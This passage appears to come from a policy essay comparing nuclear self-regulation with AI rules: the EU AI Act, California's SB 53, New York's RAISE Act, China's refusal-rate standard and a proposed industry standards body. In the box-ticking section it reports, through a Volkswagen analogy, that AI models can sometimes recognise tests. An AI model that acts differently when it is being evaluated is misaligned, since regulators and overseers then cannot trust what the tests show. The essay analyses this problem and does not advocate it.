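INPO and its members write performance objectives together that often go beyond what the law requires. Teams visit each plant, check it against the objectives, and give its managers a written report and a numerical grade. Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other power companies. In 2006, members lent more than 600 people for short assignments, and INPO had about 360 employees, some of them on longer loans from members. The visiting engineers see how another plant works and bring its better practices back to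 their own plants, so the inspections also spread tacit knowledge that a written standard leaves out.

If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but suspension would make it hard for a company to insure its plants. The plants' main property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the power companies, and it reads INPO's reports. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a plant's grade can affect what it pays for insurance, and that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems.

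The companies had strong reasons to care about each other's plants. Another accident could have turned the public against all of them. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, also points to a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the law requires every other operator to contribute.

INPO also depends on a regulator that can close a plant. Political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes the most famous example. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left.

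American plants improved under this system. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. But no similar group of plants went without INPO, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

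The NRC also had weaknesses. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some safety problems unresolved for nearly 20 years, even though it rated them "high priority". INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it dealt with such problems when the NRC didn't. Confidentiality probably makes managers franker with inspectors, but the public has to trust the result.

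Safety also paid for itself more often at nuclear plants than it does for AI developers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive as saying that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing a shutdown therefore adds to v in the adoption condition. An AI developer saves nothing comparable by stopping a stranger from misusing its model.

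Only one of the nine start-ups in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some told Camacho that they might join later, and most haven't built a reactor yet. A former NRC official said that newcomers, who haven't seen INPO's benefits, are more likely to regard it as red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's own safety culture. Self-regulation can therefore weaken the government oversight it relies on.

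### What the law requires of AI developers

The European Union has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce severe risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

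A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, tests each model, usually brings in independent evaluators, and sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta has to find another way to show that it complies.

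The code requires its signatories to adopt some safety practices but leaves them a good deal of choice. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision. The code includes filters on requests and answers as one possible safeguard but sets no standard for how well a filter has to work.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with sales of €10 billion, the largest fine would be €300 million. Even a 5% chance of that fine is an expected cost of €15 million, about enough to change the decision in the example.

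That chance depends on the inspectors. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new powers. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

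On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

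California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

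SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards but makes it illegal to ignore them. This helps with companies that publish a framework and don't follow it. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, although any company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and explain why. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if a violation were sure to bring a fine of that size, the fine would close only a fifteenth of the gap in the example, so the law probably works more through publicity, lawsuits and employees' willingness to speak up than through fines.

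New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule | What developers have to do | What they only have to disclose | Largest fine |
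|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Test the riskiest models, reduce severe risks, protect weights | Documentation, a summary of training data, serious incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Follow their own framework, protect whistleblowers | The framework, summaries of risk assessments, critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Follow their own framework | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

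None of these laws specifies a particular misuse filter or how hard one must be to break. The EU is more specific about two everyday harms. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also requires developers to put machine-readable labels on AI-made content, and older systems had until the same date to comply. More than 180 organisations have reportedly signed a separate code on labelling, including OpenAI, which uses two existing technical systems to comply. Labelling was already the most widely kept of the White House commitments, so the law mainly has to reach companies that don't yet label their content.

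### Technical standards in progress

Laws often leave the details to technical standards, many of which don't exist yet for AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an auditor can certify that a company has an orderly system for managing AI risks, but not that its models are hard to misuse.

European standards bodies are writing more detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, but they are behind schedule. Partly for this reason, the EU has postponed its rules for these uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Missing standards can delay minimum legal requirements because companies can reasonably object that nobody has told them how to comply.

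China's cybersecurity standards committee set more exact requirements in 2024. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. A numerical standard like this can spread the behavior it measures, but that may not be what outsiders mean by safety. Many of the forbidden topics are political, and a developer can meet the standard while having weak protection against biological or cyber attacks. This may help explain why Chinese companies with binding rules got low marks in the Future of Life Institute's index.

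### Why Mistral came last

Europe has the strictest general AI law, but Mistral, the leading European developer, ranked below all eight American and Chinese companies in that index. The Future of Life Institute cites Mistral's lack of a published safety framework, its weak results on safety benchmarks, and leaders who play down or dismiss the dangers of advanced AI.

Timing explains part of this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mistral might also have an unpublished framework, since the code requires developers to give theirs to the AI Office but not always to publish it. Such a framework would earn little credit in an index based mainly on public documents.

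Being European also matters less than it seems to, because the AI Act gives the same duties to anyone who sells a model in Europe, including both Anthropic and Mistral. The two companies differ in how much they gain from safety methods apart from the law. Mistral has less money than its largest rivals, so a fixed cost takes a larger share of it, and it has less to lose in a lawsuit. It also releases many open-weight models, whose safeguards outsiders can remove.

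Mistral may have expected lenient treatment. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young European companies, and Mistral had lobbied against them. In July 2025 its chief executive was among the business leaders who asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. Governments are often reluctant to fine a company they hope will compete with large foreign companies, which makes a fine less likely.

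Mistral is still responsible for its benchmark results, since it could have trained its models to do better without waiting for a regulator. But the ranking is not yet strong evidence about whether EU law works. Now that the Commission can impose fines, a better test would be whether Mistral improves more than DeepSeek, which has less to fear from them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

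Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write standards themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

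Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists four planned functions: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, spelling out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The founders were still discussing whether it should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some of those involved doubt that it has enough resources.

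The three companies first wanted a government-backed body. The White House drafted an order to create one, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

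The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels largely loses the right to do business. The plan for AI includes neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that reports don't specify what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

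The Authority would also lack most of what made INPO effective. No regulator is prepared to close an AI developer's data centre, and no mutual insurer reads inspection reports. INPO's members mostly sold electricity in different places, while these three companies compete for the same customers. They do share the original motive of INPO's members, which was fear of a disaster at another company. An agreed incident report or a trusted auditor could still give courts and buyers something to refer to.

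Critics worry more that the standards would shut out some developers. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors writing them. A standard that required developers to monitor every user would also shut out makers of open-weight models, who could never meet it, however safe their models were.

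Meta and many open-weight developers will probably not join the first round of evaluations. This spares them the cost for now, but may give them no say in which models count as "frontier" and what tests those models must pass. The Authority could assess their models later if they became capable enough. Until then, it would offer weaker protection, since attackers can choose a model from a company that hasn't joined. Membership rules would also have to be open because a safety standard that excludes rivals is suspect under competition law.

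As of the late-September reports, the Authority was still a plan. Its founders had discussed possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached, and had not decided who could join.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill looked closely at INPO when it considered how to reform offshore drilling after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Safety is not proprietary*, its chapter on the industry, called for both stronger government oversight and a transformation of oil companies' safety culture. The commission also doubted that the industry's main trade association could set reliable safety standards while lobbying for oil companies. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby. An AI standards body would have the same difficulty as the oil association if its founders also used it to influence Congress.

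### A replacement that was ready in advance

Encryption shows how much time a finished standard can save. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but they said in a joint statement that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum encryption. Both companies said they would switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had planned.

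In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for replacements for the many older cryptographic systems that a large quantum computer could break. It invited cryptographers from around the world to submit algorithms and attack one another's proposals, and published the first three standards in August 2024. When a different threat appeared in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore respond by changing a date. Without the standards, they would have had to choose new algorithms, check that they were sound, and persuade cloud companies, browser makers and customers to support the same ones.

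The standards alone did not cause this acceleration, since they had been public for more than two years and neither company had finished switching. The discovery raised L, the harm that switching would avoid, when the standards had already lowered c. Much of that harm would fall on the companies themselves, whose model weights and customer data depend on encryption, so s was also high. The companies still have to keep to their new schedule.

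Most AI safety methods have no such replacement ready. If a new attack defeated today's misuse filters, developers would have no agreed alternative design and no agreed test of whether a new filter worked. The effort of preparing a replacement in advance would be small compared with the harm of a year's delay. But the encryption contest took eight years, and a filter designed for today's models might be useless after that long.

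### Weak methods, paperwork and small rivals

A standard can preserve a poor method. American law on sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from coal plants, is an example. From the late 1970s, it in effect required new plants to install scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust. In a separate 2003 study, Popp found that inventors in this period mostly made scrubbers cheaper, but not better at removing sulphur. Inventors began to improve removal too after 1990, when Congress capped total emissions and let plants trade permits, which made each extra tonne removed worth money.

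Rules can also lead to better methods. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found that regulation and the expectation of it did more than public research spending to stimulate inventions for controlling sulphur dioxide. Once rules required plants to install the equipment, engineers learned from running it and made it cheaper and more effective. An AI safeguard that every developer has to use might likewise improve faster than an unused one, even if it is weaker at first.

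The two findings suggest that a standard should specify a result rather than a method where possible. For example, it could set a minimum cost for breaking a model's safeguards. Developers would then be free to find better safeguards, and regulators could raise the minimum as models improve. This works only for dangers that testers can reproduce. For others, a rule may have to name a method and set a date for reviewing it.

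Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A company can write an impressive framework, pass the required tests and still sell an unsafe product. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, even when not designed to, so a regulator that relies on a fixed set of questions may learn little about how a model behaves in use. Unannounced tests and records of real incidents would help, but they require skilled inspectors as well as a good rule.

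Paperwork still has some value. A developer that has to write down who can stop a release may notice that nobody has that authority, and a false statement gives employees and courts a specific claim to challenge. But governments may mistake the document for the safeguard. The NRC's critics might make this objection to its plan to inspect less on the grounds that the industry has a good safety culture.

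Standards also favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $100 million. Established companies may support a demanding standard for this reason, even if they also believe in it.

California exempts smaller companies from most duties. This protects competition, but a small developer with a highly capable model can be as dangerous as a large one. It would be better to make compliance cheaper for such companies. Governments or the leading developers could pay for shared tests, free filters and outside engineers, much as public research stations supported hybrid corn. A minimum standard could also raise profits in some parts of the industry, because in Tsoy's model a provider left to itself does less safety training than would maximize the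 combined profit of the provider and its business customers.
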